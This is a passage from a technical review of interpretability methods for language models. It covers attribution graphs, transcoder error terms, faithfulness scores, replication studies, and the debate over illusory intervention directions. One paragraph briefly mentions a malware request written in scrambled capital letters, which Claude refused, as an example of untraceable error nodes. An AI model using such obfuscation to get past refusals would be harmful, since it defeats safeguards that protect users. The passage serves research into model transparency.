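
The researchers also had considerable freedom in these case studies. They usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layers where the change had the greatest effect. Sometimes they set features to several times the negative of their original values. These choices make it easier to get an effect in the expected direction.

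A broader test made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, which adds corrections to match the original on one prompt. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 40% of the size of the change. The differences grew over the following layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, but they matched the direction of the effects slightly less well and the size clearly less well. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that one cause is that the local replacement model keeps normalisation fixed, while the original rescales its vectors after a change.

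Keeping attention fixed also hides part of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature active on the correct option, but it did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the correct year, because that step depends on where the model attends. The intervention tests also keep attention fixed, so they can't detect the omission.

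### What error terms hide

The corrections in a local replacement model are called error terms. If an MLP's output is 10 and the substitute gives 7, the error term is 3. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that error terms are specific to one input, so the local replacement model matches the original only on that input. If the MLP gives 4 on another input and the substitute gives 6, adding the old error term gives 9, which is further from 4 than the uncorrected 6.

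In an attribution graph, an error term is a node with arrows leading out but none leading in, so any path traced backward to one ends there. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for malware in a request written with scrambled capital letters. Claude refused, but almost every node on the scrambled text was an error node, and the researchers could not trace the cause of the refusal.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of errors. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt, so errors at any step lower it. If errors supply 10% of the input to every node, completeness is 0.9, but a path of four steps keeps only $0.9^4$, or 66%, of the influence. On one prompt, the graphs from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and from ordinary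 transcoders had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37).

CLTs benefit from shorter paths because errors accumulate over fewer steps. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. A CLT could therefore improve its replacement score by skipping steps that the original model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found this fault in a toy network.

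*Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a model's weights to change one fact and kept the old CLT. On prompts about that fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, but completeness fell by only about 0.06 because the error nodes absorbed much of the change. Prompts about related but unedited facts were barely affected. Someone checking only completeness could easily have missed that the CLT no longer described how the model handled the edited fact.

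Error terms also make the effects of an intervention harder to predict. An SAE splits an activation into its features and a leftover part, the error term, and a change earlier in the network affects both. The usual calculation updates the features but keeps the old error term. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that this leaves the predicted output scores of the model off by an average of 0.269, even if every new feature value is exactly right. Updating the error term as well reproduces the effect almost perfectly, so part of the intervention's effect passes through the error term rather than the features.

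### Later checks by other groups

Several groups have since repeated Anthropic's work on smaller open models. In a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode found that the graphs were generally sensible and reproduced many of the original findings. But many graphs had too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. Each graph also explains only a single case, such as 57 + 39, rather than how the model adds any two numbers. Earlier research had found that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. The graphs instead contained features that worked like entries in a lookup table, perhaps because transcoder training preserves information but not its geometry.

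A replacement model can match the original's outputs more closely without producing a better graph. In one of the report's experiments, further training of transcoders for GPT-2 reduced the KL divergence between the replacement model and the original from 0.33 to 0.20, but the graph's replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* compared a CLT with an existing analysis of how GPT-2 produces a later end year when it completes a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17". The CLT found meaningful structure, but there were hints that it divided the mechanism differently from the earlier analysis. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied the method to FLUX.1, an image generator. Its graphs predicted the effects of deleting features in the original model about as well as Anthropic's had, in a similar but not identical test. Such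 graphs therefore seem able to predict which effects will be large in models other than Anthropic's.

### Interventions that work through an unused path

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied interventions on a single direction $v$ of length 1. These replace a layer's activation $h_B$ with

$$h_B+(v\cdot h_A-v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

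where $h_A$ is the activation on another input. Only the component along $v$ changes. Distributed alignment search, the method from causal abstraction that looks for an algorithm's variables in rotated activations, uses interventions of this kind.

Their toy example is a network that copies its input $x$ using three hidden units:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2h_2+h_3$$

Only the third unit carries the signal from input to output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is zero for every input. Suppose $x=1$ and we give the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ the value it would have for $x=5$. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. Setting the third unit to its value for $x=5$ would give the same output. The direction is misleading because its value varies with the input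 only through the first unit, while changing it affects the output only through the second. The parasite features later found in Llama 3.1 8B have the same structure.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. If a text mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". A direction in one MLP layer seemed to record the order of the names, although earlier research had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream whose role they could confirm with further experiments, so they don't reject the method altogether.

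They found the same problem with facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Intervening on one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the layer's weights. This may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" and regard these results as facts about how networks represent information. They also criticise the test for illusory directions. Makelov and colleagues repeat the intervention with only the part of a direction that can affect the layer's output, and count the direction as illusory if the effect is much smaller.

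Wu and colleagues applied this test to the third unit of the toy network, which both sides consider correct. The part of (0, 0, 1) that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Intervening along this part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, while intervening along the full direction raises it to 5, so the correct unit would fail the test. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, which would therefore score higher than the correct one.

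This example, however, depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues say that Makelov and colleagues' code does this, and that it makes the problem worse. In the toy network, rescaling instead corrects the output to 5. But the output also becomes 5 for the misleading direction, so both directions pass the rescaled test.

Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. In the MLP layers, the interventions changed the model's answer as intended at most 4.2% of the time, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the original sentences right. Wu and colleagues see the low rate as a failure to find any relevant structure, since their own studies often reach much higher rates. Makelov and colleagues had mainly measured how far the interventions narrowed the gap between the scores for the two names. That measure can detect an effect too weak to change the answer.

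The two sides disagree more about what a successful intervention proves than about the mathematics. In the toy network, deleting the first two units never changes the output on a normal input, and deleting the third always makes it zero. A description in which the first two units copy the input is therefore wrong about how the network normally works, even though it correctly predicts the result of one intervention. This test requires deleting both units entirely, because removing only the misleading direction changes the hidden units to $(x/2,\,-x/2,\,x)$ and the output to zero, which would make an unused path look essential.

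### What each test misses

Tests on new inputs can show that a simplified model fits only familiar data, as with the four-dimensional attention head. A shortcut that always gives the right answer, like the Boolean CLT that matched its network on all 16 possible inputs, passes every such test, but interventions can expose it. Interventions don't test whatever researchers hold fixed, such as attention patterns, and they can succeed through a path that the network does not use.

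Deletion can show that a path is unused, but it can miss a part that matters if another part takes over. The result also depends on what replaces the deleted parts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared known circuits with altered versions of the same size. On the task with Mary and John, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 33.9% of comparisons when the average activation replaced each deleted part, and in 3.9% when zeros did.

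Šekrst and Geld point out that researchers can learn from output agreement only what behaviour reveals about a mechanism. This is true no matter how unusual the inputs are.
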